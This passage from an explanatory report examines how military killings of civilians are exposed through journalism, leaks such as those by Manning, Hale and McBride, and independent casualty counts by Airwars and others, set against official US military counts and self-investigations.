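Delays in exposing these killings seem to have shrunk from decades to weeks, and cameras and satellite images probably explain some of the change. But the comparison is skewed, because a killing from 2010 that takes 49 years to emerge won't be known until 2059. The recent cases known so far are necessarily those that came to light quickly.

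### Places reporters do not reach

In early 2006 Haditha had no working phones and one internet café. Time called McGirk back while he was on his way there, partly because a bomb had just badly injured an American television correspondent elsewhere in Iraq. The editors considered sending him with a military unit, but thought witnesses would not speak freely in front of the force they were accusing. The newspaper chain Knight Ridder was the first American news organisation to get somebody into the town, an Iraqi correspondent who spent four days travelling for one day of interviews. His bureau chief, Nancy Youssef, told Robertson that if anyone had learned she was there, she, the correspondent and their driver would have died. The chain did not print the correspondent's name.

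The work is also expensive. AP's team did more than 220 interviews in the United States and about 100 in South Korea, many of them with people who turned out to know nothing. A newspaper can only occasionally spend eight months on an investigation like this, and an editor has to approve the cost before knowing whether it will produce a story.

Other journalists may not pursue a killing even when it is well documented. The New York Times did not mention Time's findings about Haditha in the days after they appeared. Most of the American press took up the story two months later, after Representative John Murtha, a former Marine, said that troops had killed civilians "in cold blood". Thomas Ricks of the Washington Post told Robertson that 15 dead Iraqis were not big news in a country where hundreds could die in a day. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch said he had a "laundry list" of similar episodes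 that journalists had not pursued.

The New Yorker argued that the impact of a war crime often depends on how horrifying the published images are, and Common Dreams quotes the passage to contrast Haditha with Abu Ghraib. But American networks broadcast the Haditha video in March 2006, and most newspapers still waited for Murtha to speak out. Images probably help most when they show the offenders as well as the dead, as the Abu Ghraib photographs did. Newspapers are unlikely to report a killing in a place with no camera, no human rights group and no road safe enough for a reporter.

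### Errors and objections

AP's No Gun Ri story contained one serious error. Edward Daily, who gave some of its most vivid quotations, said he had been a machine gunner at the bridge, but he had been a mechanic and did not join the battalion until 1951. He later pleaded guilty to defrauding the government of more than $300,000 in veterans' benefits. Salon's *What really happened at No Gun Ri?* (2002) reports that AP received his service record in December 1999, weeks before it entered the story for a Pulitzer Prize, and that Hanley was still defending him the following March.

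Hanley replied that Daily's account was irrelevant given the more than 60 other American and Korean witnesses. Robert Bateman, an army major who wrote a book attacking the story, thought Daily had contaminated their accounts. Daily was popular in the regiment's veterans' association, and at least one other veteran insisted that he remembered him at the bridge. Veterans who have swapped stories for years are not independent witnesses. The survivors' accounts and the army's records do not have this weakness, so the core of the story holds up without Daily's testimony.

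The death toll is much less certain. Bateman estimated about 35 deaths, while AP's witnesses put the figure in the hundreds. Aerial photographs taken about a week after the Americans withdrew show no bodies or mass graves. Hanley said villagers had piled the dead under the bridge and covered them with earth. South Korean authorities have certified at least 163 people as dead or missing.

The military's complaints about the Haditha coverage were mostly about tone and timing. General James Conway, who commanded the Marine Corps after Hagee, called some of it sensational and asked people to wait for the courts. Gary Myers, who defended one of the accused Marines, said the press gave far less space to his client's exoneration than to the accusations. Both had a point, since Murtha announced an investigation's result before it had finished, and reporters paid less attention as the cases collapsed.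 Myers also doubted that anyone would have been charged without Time's reporting, because he believed there had been no crime. McGirk agreed that the military would not have investigated without the magazine, but drew the opposite conclusion.

### The Pentagon's press rules since October 2025

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced that news organisations must pledge not to gather information, even if unclassified, unless officials had authorised its release (Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026)). The final policy, in force from October, let officials take away a reporter's pass for ordinary work such as asking sources questions. Nearly the whole Pentagon press corps handed in their badges instead of signing, according to *The New York Times v. U.S. Department of Defense*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which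 supports the newspaper's lawsuit.

The New York Times sued in December. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that key parts of the policy were unlawful because they violated the reporters' rights to free speech and due process (Associated Press, *Judge sides with New York Times in challenge to Pentagon policy*, 2026). Three days later the Pentagon said it would close the corridor where reporters had worked for decades (Cooper, *Pentagon will remove media offices*, 2026). New rules also required reporters to have an escort inside the building. Friedman found these unlawful too, and wrote that the department could not reinstate an illegal policy "under the guise of taking 'new' action" (Vile, *New York Times v. Department of Defense*, 2026).

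Around the start of July, a judge ordered the Pentagon to lift the escort rule for the newspaper's journalists (ABC News, *Judge orders Pentagon to lift policy*, 2026). In mid-July, an appeals court reinstated the rule by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026), but only while the lawsuit continues (Cobb, *Pentagon's Escort Policy for Journalists Temporarily Reinstated By Court*, 2026).

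Reporters were still able to expose the second boat strike without desks at the Pentagon. The Post described it the month after the press corps walked out. Most of the earlier stories came from archives, foreign bureaus and an Ohio newsroom, but reporters inside the Pentagon helped to confirm the Haditha killings. Tom Bowman of National Public Radio, who had covered the Pentagon for nine years, checked Murtha's accusation by calling people he had known for a long time. A new reporter who can walk the corridors only with an escort will find it harder to make such contacts, and an officer who wants to talk will have to do it somewhere else.

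## Unauthorized leaks

A leak is a disclosure outside every channel the law protects. An American soldier can lawfully take secret evidence of a crime to an inspector general, or to members of Congress cleared to see it, but can go to prison for giving the same evidence to a newspaper.

People have several reasons for taking that risk. The lawful channel may lead back to the people they accuse, as it did for Hugh Thompson after My Lai. Classification prevents victims and outside experts from checking a complaint. Some leakers have already complained without result. Others object to something that breaks no rule, so an inspector general can do little for them.

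### Chelsea Manning

Manning was a 22-year-old army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In January 2010 she went home on leave with a copy of the army's databases of incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. *Transcript* (O'Brien, 2013) records the statement she later read to a military court. Manning said she first called the Washington Post, where a reporter did not seem to take her seriously, and then the New York Times, which never answered her message. On 3 February she uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. She did not mention complaining to an inspector general or to Congress.

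Later that month she sent WikiLeaks a video recorded from an American helicopter in Baghdad on 12 July 2007. The crew had killed a group of men, two of whom worked for Reuters, and had then fired on a van that stopped to help a wounded man, injuring children inside. Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act. Central Command had replied that it could not say when it would decide on the request, and that the video might no longer exist. Manning's colleagues had found a copy on a shared drive and argued about whether the attack on the van broke the rules.

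WikiLeaks published the video on 5 April 2010, almost 33 months after the attack. Some of the crew's radio conversation had already appeared in a book by David Finkel, a Washington Post reporter, where Manning recognised it. The printed words had not caused an outcry like the one over the video, just as CNN's description of the Abu Ghraib photographs had not caused one like that over the photographs themselves. The army, which had cleared the crews in 2007, did not reopen the case.

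The Iraq reports, which WikiLeaks published that October, described Iraqi forces torturing prisoners. They also referred to an order that told American troops not to investigate such abuse unless coalition forces had taken part. Manning had met a similar attitude in March, after Iraqi police detained 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature that turned out to be a scholarly critique of corruption in the prime minister's government. When she reported this, officers told her to "drop it" and help the police find more print shops. She complained to her section's sergeant, then sent the file to WikiLeaks, which wanted more confirmation and did not publish it. This was the only disclosure in her statement that followed a complaint to superiors, and it came a month after her first leak.

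The army arrested Manning in May 2010. In 2013 a military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most of the other charges and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence, and she left prison in May 2017.

### Daniel Hale

Hale served in Afghanistan as an Air Force intelligence analyst, helping to locate people for drone strikes. In 2014, while working for a defence contractor, he printed secret documents about the strikes and gave them to a reporter. The Intercept published them in October 2015. Hale had criticised drone warfare in public, but he does not appear to have complained to an inspector general or Congress.

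Some of the documents covered a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan whose airstrikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013. Of those, 35 were the intended targets. The source told The Intercept that the military counted the others as enemies unless evidence emerged to clear them. Some of the others may well have been fighters too, so the figures do not show how many civilians died. But they suggest that the military's count of civilian deaths depended on how it labelled people it could not identify.

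The documents described a policy rather than one soldier's crime, and nobody is known to have been punished for what they described. Hale pleaded guilty to one charge under the Espionage Act in 2021 and was sentenced to 45 months in prison.

### David McBride

McBride, a lawyer for Australia's special forces, thought the military was investigating its soldiers too much. According to *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024), the ACT Supreme Court's sentencing judgment, he believed commanders were opening murder inquiries into civilian deaths without grounds for suspicion, to satisfy politicians and the press.

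McBride tried lawful channels first. In May 2014 he complained to the federal police, who told him he had described no crime, and to the military's inspector general, who appointed a former judge and a navy captain to investigate. Before they finished, McBride gave his submission and its supporting documents to two journalists, neither of whom published anything. In August 2015 the investigators reported that they could not substantiate many of his complaints but had found that military police used some invalid warrants. McBride read their report and raised no concerns about it with the inspector general's office. In May 2016 he gave a larger set of documents to Daniel Oakes of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation.

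Oakes read them and concluded the opposite. When he warned McBride that his story would describe special forces killing people unnecessarily, McBride told him never to call again. The Afghan Files appeared in July 2017. An official inquiry, which the military had begun before it knew of the leak, later found evidence that Australian troops had unlawfully killed 39 people, The Independent reports. By the time McBride went to prison in May 2024, prosecutors had charged one man with murder, Australia's first war crime charge against a current or former member of its forces, according to CNN (2024).

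McBride pleaded guilty to three charges and was sentenced to five years and eight months in prison. Garbutt-Young and Brown report in *'Happy to be out'* that he was released on parole in August 2026, after 27 months.

The judge, David Mossop, gave McBride no credit for the public good the articles did, because they were "the exact opposite" of what he intended. That is a fair way to judge McBride, but the articles were still useful to readers because journalists could interpret the documents for themselves. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the evidence was verifiable, so people could learn from it without sharing the leaker's preferences.

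### The Sde Teiman video

On 5 July 2024 Israeli reservists at the Sde Teiman base assaulted a Palestinian detainee they were guarding. Doctors found broken ribs, a lung injury and a rectal tear. The alarm chain worked at first. Medical staff reported the injuries, and military police took about 100 witness statements, seized security footage and arrested nine soldiers on 29 July. *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case* (Shany and Cohen, 2026) describes how right-wing protesters, some of them members of parliament, demonstrated against the arrests, and how some protesters broke into the base.

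Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, the military advocate general, headed the military's legal service and was responsible for its prosecutions. She secretly ordered the release of a short clip of the footage, which Channel 12 broadcast on 6 August. She later said she had wanted to counter a false campaign against the investigators, whom critics accused of acting without evidence. The authorities already had the video, so the leak gave new information only to the public.

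Her deputy then led an inquiry into the leak but did not name its source. The police suspect that the inquiry was a cover-up. They opened a criminal investigation on 29 October 2025, and she resigned two days later.

Military prosecutors had charged five of the soldiers in February 2025, but her successor, Itay Ofir, withdrew the charges in March 2026. IDF's *The Military Advocate General's Decision to Withdraw the Indictment* (2026) gives Ofir's reasons. The detainee had returned to Gaza under the October 2025 ceasefire deal and might never testify. The footage did not show the whole assault. The leak, the alleged cover-up and a televised interview with an investigator had harmed the soldiers' right to a fair trial, and the police investigation would cause more delay. Shany and Cohen doubt that prosecutors had to drop the case. They ask why nobody took the detainee's testimony before his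 release, and suggest that a plea bargain was possible. The leak gave the defence one of its best arguments, though it probably did not end the prosecution by itself.

The military dismissed Tomer-Yerushalmi and cancelled an addition to her pension, according to JNS's *IDF’s top lawyer dismissed over role in Sde Teiman affair*. The Jerusalem Post reports that the police have finished their investigation, but a member of parliament and a campaign group have asked the High Court for another hearing on how the state is handling the case.

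### What a leaker can argue in court

The US Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. Prosecutors must show that the leaker acted wilfully and that the information could harm the United States or help another country, but not that it did any harm or that the leaker intended any. Congress included no exception for exposing a crime, and judges have generally kept evidence of good motives from juries, so defendants can usually raise it only at sentencing. The Justice Department still uses the law against people who talk to the press. In October 2026 it charged Ian James Brinksman, a former CIA contractor, with supplying classified information for five articles, according to *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of "fact-based evidence"* (Poulson, 2026).

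The main argument for this rule is that a jury sees only a few of a government's secrets and cannot easily tell how dangerous it is to publish one of them. If good intentions were a defence, any official could publish a secret and hope that a jury agreed. But the rule also means that a court never has to ask whether the secret was hiding a crime.

Canada lets officials defend a leak by arguing that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the interest in secrecy. They must normally have reported the wrongdoing first to a senior official and then to a review body, and received no adequate response. Britain gives intelligence officers no such defence, as its highest court confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer.

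Australia's whistleblower law of 2013 can protect officials who go public after an internal report has failed. When McBride complained to the military's inspector general, the law did not cover such complaints. An officer in the inspector general's office explained how to have his submission treated as a protected disclosure, but he chose not to do so. He later claimed immunity under the law but dropped the claim in 2022, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Dark day for democracy as military whistleblower David McBride imprisoned*. He then argued that he had a duty to act in the public interest. The trial judge and the court of appeal rejected this argument (Lawyers Weekly), and in October 2025 Australia's highest court refused to hear the case (High Court of Australia, *McBride v The King*, 2025).

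In Israel, Tomer-Yerushalmi's arrest raised concern because the law offers whistleblowers limited protection, according to International IDEA's *Israel* (2025).

### The case against leaking

Leaked documents can identify people who have secretly helped an army. Manning assured WikiLeaks that her incident reports were free of "any source identifying information", but the Afghan reports it published named Afghans who had cooperated with American forces. No analyst could have checked hundreds of thousands of reports by hand. Manning told the court that the diplomatic cables, which she sent later, were the only documents she "was not absolutely certain couldn't harm the United States".

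At Chelsea Manning's sentencing, Robert Carr, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified that he knew of nobody killed because the leaked reports had named them. His testimony is good evidence against the worst predictions made in 2010, but weaker evidence that the leak was harmless, because a count of deaths would not include any informants who stopped talking out of fear.

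In McBride's case, both sides agreed that publishing many of the documents would probably have damaged Australian security. He had kept 235 of them at home in plastic tubs, which were in a living-room cupboard while prospective buyers walked through the house. Australia had to warn its allies. Nobody investigated whether a visitor had looked in the tubs, and there was no evidence that anyone except the journalists had read the files. Mossop declined to call the harm or the risk "low".

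Another objection is that leakers choose what the public sees. The Sde Teiman broadcast mixed images from two detention facilities without clearly distinguishing them, which helped politicians claim that the video was doctored. A leaker can avoid this by releasing everything, but a complete archive names more people. Journalists who hold the full documents and publish only part of them can reduce both risks, but this requires trusting the journalists.

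The most serious objection is that leaking is undemocratic. Voters choose the officials who decide what stays secret, and nobody elected Manning. If civilian leaders have a right to be wrong, as Feaver argues, an analyst who dislikes a war should not overrule them. But voters cannot hold a government responsible for killings it conceals, and an official who hides an abuse also takes a decision away from them. This reply is strong for the helicopter video and the drone figures but weak for the cables, most of which exposed no abuse and which Manning herself compared to gossip.

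### Were the leaks a last resort?

None of the four leakers clearly meets that description. Manning tried newspapers before WikiLeaks, but no official channel before her first leak. Hale seems to have tried no official channel either. McBride used two, but leaked secret files before the second had finished its work. In August 2016 the head of the official Afghanistan inquiry emailed McBride to invite him to talk. McBride never answered, and does not remember the message. The inquiry still used his lawful submission to identify issues to investigate.

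Tomer-Yerushalmi ran the prosecution, so she hardly needed another channel. She could have defended the investigators publicly or sought permission to release the footage. She leaked it to protect a lawful process from political attack, but the leak harmed that process.

Lawful complaints might not have worked. Manning had little reason to expect a complaint about the video to achieve much, because the army had already cleared the helicopter crews and Reuters had been waiting years for an answer to its request. An inspector general could have checked whether the strikes Hale opposed followed the rules, but Hale's objection was largely to the rules themselves. Congress could have changed them, and some members might have listened to him. The judge who sentenced Hale said he could have spoken out without taking any documents. He could have, but the public would have had only a former analyst's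 word against the Pentagon's.

These four are also unusual because the authorities identified them. Whoever gave Hersh the Taguba report has never been publicly named, so outsiders cannot know whether that person complained to a superior first.

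## Official and independent counts of civilians killed

The drone documents that Daniel Hale leaked suggested that the American military's count of civilian deaths depended on how it labelled people it could not identify. Groups outside the armed forces keep their own counts, which are usually higher. For one city, the official and independent counts differed by a factor of ten. The best-known outside counter is Airwars, a London non-profit that records civilians harmed by airstrikes and artillery. It also raises alarms by sending its findings to the militaries concerned. These alarms tend to fail at confirmation, the last step of the alarm chain, because the people who must confirm reports about American strikes work for the American military.

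### How the military decides

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes a standard procedure for handling reports of dead civilians, which the Pentagon told all its commands to use in December 2023. A report may come from a pilot, a news site, a relative or a campaign group. Assessment staff check that it gives a date, a time, a specific place and some sign that American forces may have hurt people there. If something is missing, they try to get it from the source. Then they search military records for an operation that fits. If they find none, they can recommend going no further.

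Reports that get past this point go to people who took no direct part in the strike. They look at planning data, drone video, intelligence, news and social media, and decide whether American forces "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because some reason to believe the report is enough unless other evidence gives a stronger reason to disbelieve it. A believable account from a village should therefore pass if there is no evidence against it. In the war against Islamic State, though, most outside reports were rejected before anyone applied this test.

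### How Airwars decides

Airwars' researchers read local-language news and social media every day, including residents' groups and pages that commemorate the dead. They archive what they find and give all sources on the same strike a single code, according to Airwars' *Source library explanatory note*. A second team then reviews the sources, records the range of deaths they give, and locates the strike as precisely as the images allow. A post that names a school does not establish an exact location unless an image shows that the strike hit the school.

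Airwars' *Methodology* lists the grades that each incident can receive.

- Confirmed: a military has accepted responsibility.
- Fair: two or more credible sources report the harm, and a military probably or certainly struck nearby that day.
- Weak: there is only one source, though it often supplies names and photographs.
- Contested: sources disagree about who was responsible.
- Discounted: the dead were fighters, somebody else probably killed them, or probably no civilian came to harm.

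Airwars does not grade an incident higher because several reports repeat the same source. An alleged American strike injured three people in Sanaa, the Yemeni capital, on 2 May 2025, but Airwars' *USYEM250502a* (2025) grades the incident "weak" because every account quoted the same health ministry.

Airwars says it often cannot verify claims any further, so both it and the military judge them mostly from a distance. The military relies on aerial views, and Airwars relies on material from other people's phones.

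### How one strike gets two answers

Most of the evidence on how the two methods conflict comes from Iraq and Syria, where a US-led Coalition began bombing Islamic State in 2014. The Coalition often asked Airwars for help with reports of civilian deaths. In 2021, after a long lawsuit, the New York Times published more than 1,300 of the military's assessments, and Airwars used them to check what the Coalition had done with the information Airwars gave it. Airwars reported in *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (Responsible Statecraft, 2022) that the Coalition had accepted three of the 70 incidents that Airwars could match to a file. These 70 were probably harder to assess than average, since the Coalition asked for help when it lacked information, but the files show how reports failed.

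The Coalition rejected some reports because of problems with the location. On 3 January 2017, airstrikes reportedly killed up to 22 civilians in eastern Mosul. The Coalition asked which deaths belonged to which of three neighbourhoods, and Airwars sent the exact time and coordinates of a strike in one of them, Ma'moon. The Coalition then closed the file because it had made no strikes in another, Mushayrifa. In 15 of the 70 cases, it rejected the report rather than search several areas. In at least 18, the Coalition reached its verdict before Airwars replied, and Airwars found no sign that it reopened any of them.

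Precise strike locations don't help if the log leaves out strikes. Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation, quote an Air Force captain who said the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. When they asked about a bombed water plant in the Iraqi town of Qaiyara, analysts said the Coalition was unlikely to have hit it, because the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres away. But the Coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant. It had also filmed an unlogged hit on the town's main bridge. A spokesman explained that aircraft had made several strikes within an hour and the log included only one.

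Airwars and the Pentagon have similar written definitions of a civilian. Airwars counts people who were taking no active part in hostilities, and the Pentagon leaves out civilians who lost their protection by joining in. They differ in what they assume about someone killed when they have little information about that person. In September 2015 the Coalition destroyed two houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It posted a video of the strike, which it described as hitting a car-bomb factory.

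The Razzo strike also shows that the military can find a report of civilian deaths credible and still leave them out of its public tally. After a relative wrote about the deaths in the New York Times, an assessment in October 2015 found the report credible and recommended a full investigation. Nobody added the four deaths to the tally, an omission that a spokesman later called "an administrative oversight". Razzo, who knew nothing of the assessment, took a nine-page file to the American embassy in Baghdad and got no useful answer. The Coalition confirmed the strike to Khan and Gopal in December 2016, 15 months after it happened. In March 2017 an army lawyer offered Razzo $15,000. Razzo, who had estimated his family's property losses and medical bills at about $535,000, refused.

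Finally, the Coalition did not routinely send anyone to look. On 25 September 2017 it bombed a five-storey building in the Syrian city of Raqqa, killing at least 32 civilians, 20 of them children, according to Airwars (2019). Four families had been sheltering in the basement, where no aircraft could have seen them. The Coalition dismissed the report as "non credible".

The Coalition's initial assessment was a set of yes-or-no questions, and a single no ended it. If a true report had an 80% chance of passing each of five independent questions, its chance of passing all five would be 0.8^5, or 33%. Two thirds of true reports would fail before anyone weighed the evidence as a whole.

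### The survey of 103 airstrikes

Airwars can count only deaths that somebody has reported. Khan and Gopal wanted to know how often airstrikes killed civilians, whether or not anyone had complained. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had recently lost: the town centres of Qaiyara and Shura, and the Aden district of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 places there that airstrikes had hit under Islamic State's rule. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images, and mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived.

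Iraqi aircraft had bombed the same places, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to Air Force analysts at the base in Qatar that ran the air war, to find out which strikes were the Coalition's. The log showed a Coalition strike within 50 metres of 30 sites, and at six of these, strikes had killed at least 21 civilians. Widening the distance to 600 metres raised the count to 65 sites, and at 15 of these, strikes had killed at least 54 civilians. Either way, about one strike in five had killed a civilian. By the Coalition's figures, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had done so, or one in 157. In about half of the cases where civilians died, Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby.

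The thirty strikes are a small sample and were not chosen at random. A random sample of this size with the same result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 37%, and even 10% is about 15 times the official rate. Khan and Gopal argue that their choice was conservative because it left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and the months after December 2016, when more commanders could call in strikes. But all three areas were built-up, and many of the 14,000 strikes presumably hit trucks and trenches with few civilians around, so one in five may well be too high for the whole campaign. Even if strikes elsewhere killed no civilians, though, the official figure could be right only if no more than about 3% of strikes hit places like these.

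The survey also found deaths that independent counts had missed. A strike in Qaiyara killed two of Inas Hamadi's children, aged eight and five, and no public database recorded their deaths. Chris Woods, who then directed Airwars, told Khan and Gopal that the group might be missing many deaths in Iraq because local reporting there was weaker than elsewhere. Airwars (2017) reported that the Coalition had not commented publicly on the article three weeks after it appeared.

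### Raqqa and the casualty files

Amnesty International and Airwars combined their methods in Raqqa, which the Coalition and its local allies took from Islamic State between June and October 2017. Amnesty's researchers spent about two months in the city, visited more than 200 strike locations and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. Over 3,000 volunteers used satellite images to work out when each of 11,000 buildings was hit. Airwars supplied its records of 429 incidents, and the researchers used victims' names to match the sets of evidence.

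Amnesty International and Airwars concluded in April 2019 that Coalition strikes on Raqqa had killed at least 1,600 civilians. The Coalition had admitted 159 deaths. The researchers had names for more than 1,000 of the dead and had verified 641 of them on the ground, so the evidence for those deaths is much stronger than for the rest. Some of the named victims may not have been killed by Coalition strikes, since one Airwars researcher described them as killed by the Coalition "and its proxies on the ground". But the 641 verified deaths alone are four times the official figure. The Coalition replied that it had already dealt with 43 of the 86 allegations Amnesty had sent, and asked for more details of the other 43.

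Over the whole campaign in Iraq and Syria, Airwars counted at least 8,168 civilians likely killed, while the Coalition accepted 1,417 deaths. The New York Times reviewed the military's files and found that assessors had dismissed many allegations with little evaluation. Its reporters also visited a sample of places where the military had accepted or rejected a report, and found hundreds of uncounted deaths.

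### The military's case against outside counts

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend commanded the Coalition until 2017. In *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*, which Airwars published unedited, he argues that critics cannot make the Coalition's detailed assessments and often depend on questionable sources. He thought publishing their claims strengthened Islamic State's hold on civilians. The Coalition had judged 258 of 270 allegations from Airwars not credible, and only 0.32% of its engagements had led to a credible report of casualties.

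This is partly right. Airwars has no access to strike logs or drone video, and it may not be able to tell from a photograph of a ruined house whether the bomb was Iraqi or American. Islamic State controlled what people in Mosul and Raqqa could safely post, and it had a strong incentive to blame the Coalition for deaths that its own mines and snipers caused.

Townsend's figures are weaker than they look. The Coalition rejected 119 of the 258 allegations because its log showed no strike nearby, a reason that holds only if the log was complete. It called another 60 too vague. The other 79 include some that it was still assessing, so Townsend counted cases without a verdict as rejections. The 0.32% is a share of 51,038 engagements, but one strike can include several engagements. As a share of the 24,160 strikes, the same cases come to about 0.7%, or one in 148. The figure also counts only casualties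 the Coalition had accepted, so it cannot show that the Coalition was right to reject the other allegations.

In *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*, Renner, a professor at the Air War College, notes that Islamic State killed more than 23,000 Iraqi civilians between April 2014 and October 2016, by Iraq Body Count's figures. He adds that an Iraqi general or his delegate approved every Coalition strike in Iraq, and that officers took care to use small and precise weapons. These are good reasons to think that the war was worth fighting and that the precautions were genuine, but they have no bearing on whether the count was right, since a general could consider the deaths justified and still admit to all of them. Renner also sets the 103 sites that Khan's team visited against the more than 118,000 munitions dropped, but the reliability of a sample depends mainly on its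 size and on how the researchers chose it, and hardly at all on how much they left out.

Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air forces in the region, took a milder view. He told Khan and Gopal that the military sees "what we see from altitude", that the two reporters had talked to people on the ground, and that finding the truth would require both kinds of information.

### The annual report to Congress

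Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2018 requires the defence secretary to report to Congress's defence committees each year on civilian casualties from American operations in the previous year. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), Congress passed the requirement after pressure from campaigners, including Airwars, and few other militaries publish anything similar. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), which covers 2024, lists two deaths. Central Command had accepted no deaths in Yemen that year and was still assessing eight reports from outside groups. The next edition gives no outcome for those eight reports.

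That edition, which covers 2025, reached Congress in August 2026. It includes a seven-week bombing campaign against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed group that controls much of northern Yemen. Central Command accepted that three strikes had killed 153 civilians and injured 243.

| Date in 2025 | Target area | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
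| 28 April | Saada, where the strike hit a migrant detention centre | 68 | 47 |

The text below the official table swaps the two figures for Saada, but the totals fit only the table.

Airwars had referred all three strikes to the military. Outside groups had also reported the 15 other Yemeni incidents that Central Command was still assessing. In Iraq and Syria, by contrast, Khan and Gopal found that the Coalition had learned of most of the deaths it acknowledged from its own internal reports.

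The people at the port knew about the deaths at once, and Houthi television showed the bodies. Central Command said at the time that it had not intended "to harm the people of Yemen", according to Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025, Pentagon finds* (2026). It acknowledged the 80 deaths almost 16 months after the strike. No assessor visited any of the three sites or interviewed witnesses, because the area was contested. The military decided not to pay any of the families. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) calls for war crimes investigations of the attacks on the port and the detention centre.

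Three outside groups have higher totals for the campaign. The Intercept is the source for the Yemen Data Project's figure. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) counts 213 deaths since December 2023, 208 of them in President Trump's second term, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

| Campaign | Official deaths | Independent count | Official share |
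|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | 1,417 | At least 8,168 (Airwars) | 17% |
| Raqqa, 2017 | 159 | At least 1,600 (Amnesty and Airwars) | 10% |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | At least 224 (Airwars) | 68% |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | At least 238 (Yemen Data Project) | 64% |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 | 208 (Mwatana for Human Rights) | 74% |

The official share is far higher for Yemen because the military has accepted the two largest incidents. Airwars' 224 deaths come from at least 30 incidents, of which the military has accepted only three, so the higher share doesn't show that it had become much better at confirming reports. When the military and Airwars both accept that a strike killed civilians, their tolls are close. The official toll for Ras Isa is 80, compared with Airwars' count of at least 84, and for Sanaa it is higher than Airwars' first estimate of three or four. They disagree mostly about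 smaller strikes, which leave fewer witnesses and pictures.

Outside evidence can change an official count years later. Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, killed a woman and a child on 1 April 2018. After civil society groups sent it information, its staff re-examined the video with new methods and found in 2025 that the strike had also killed a teenage boy. The military also accepted eight deaths in a January 2018 raid at Al Baghdadi, Iraq. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, adds these eight deaths to the boy's for a total of nine, but notes that dozens of victims from 2025 remain unaccounted for.

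Southern Command assessed that its strikes on suspected drug boats killed no civilians in 2025. The military announced the strikes itself and had video of them, so the usual difficulties don't explain this figure. It depends entirely on the definition of a civilian, because the administration calls the dead "narco-terrorists". Annie Shiel of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that the United States had, by its own count, killed more than 100 people on the boats that year, and that they were civilians "simply accused of a crime". Counting them would raise the official total from 153 to more than 250.

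The next edition will have to cover the war in Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab. Emily Tripp, who directs Airwars, says American forces hit 13,000 targets there in 40 days, ten times as many as in the Yemen campaign. Central Command still has to finish its 15 Yemeni cases without the common database, which the Pentagon stopped funding. An official asked The Intercept how the one person left on the command's civilian-harm team would get through hundreds of cases from Iran.

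## Militaries investigating themselves

When an armed force receives an allegation of misconduct, it usually investigates itself. In the American system, an allegation can pass through five steps, and the person deciding at each step has a stake in the outcome.

| Step | Who decides | That person's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment: is the report credible? | Staff of the command that ran the operation | Their own commander's record, and a backlog of other reports |
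| Commander's inquiry: what happened? | A commander, who appoints an officer to investigate and then approves or rejects the findings | May have approved the operation |
| Criminal investigation: is there evidence of a crime? | Agents of the service's own criminal investigators | Need commanders to notify them early and get them safely to the scene |
| Decision to charge | Special trial counsels for murder and manslaughter since December 2023, commanders for most other offences | Counsels want cases they can win, and commanders often know the accused |
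| Publication | The command or the defence secretary's office | The department's reputation, and sometimes their own |

The commander's inquiry often matters most, because the later steps depend on what it finds. The investigating officer is rarely a detective, and may need a good evaluation from the superiors who will read the findings. The commander can also limit what the inquiry covers, as Sanchez did when he asked for one that covered only the Abu Ghraib guards and only events from 1 November 2003 onward.

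Even an honest investigating officer can reach the wrong conclusion. The soldiers are on the same base and can write statements within days, while reaching the villagers may take an armed convoy. An officer who collects the easy evidence and then runs out of time will mostly have the soldiers' version.

### How thoroughly investigators look

*In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, examined 228 American investigations of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators had visited the site in about one case in six and interviewed civilian witnesses in about one in five. The report used only files the government had released, so they are not a random sample. Some sites were too dangerous to visit, but investigators can still telephone people who live nearby, as Time's reporter did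 with Haditha.

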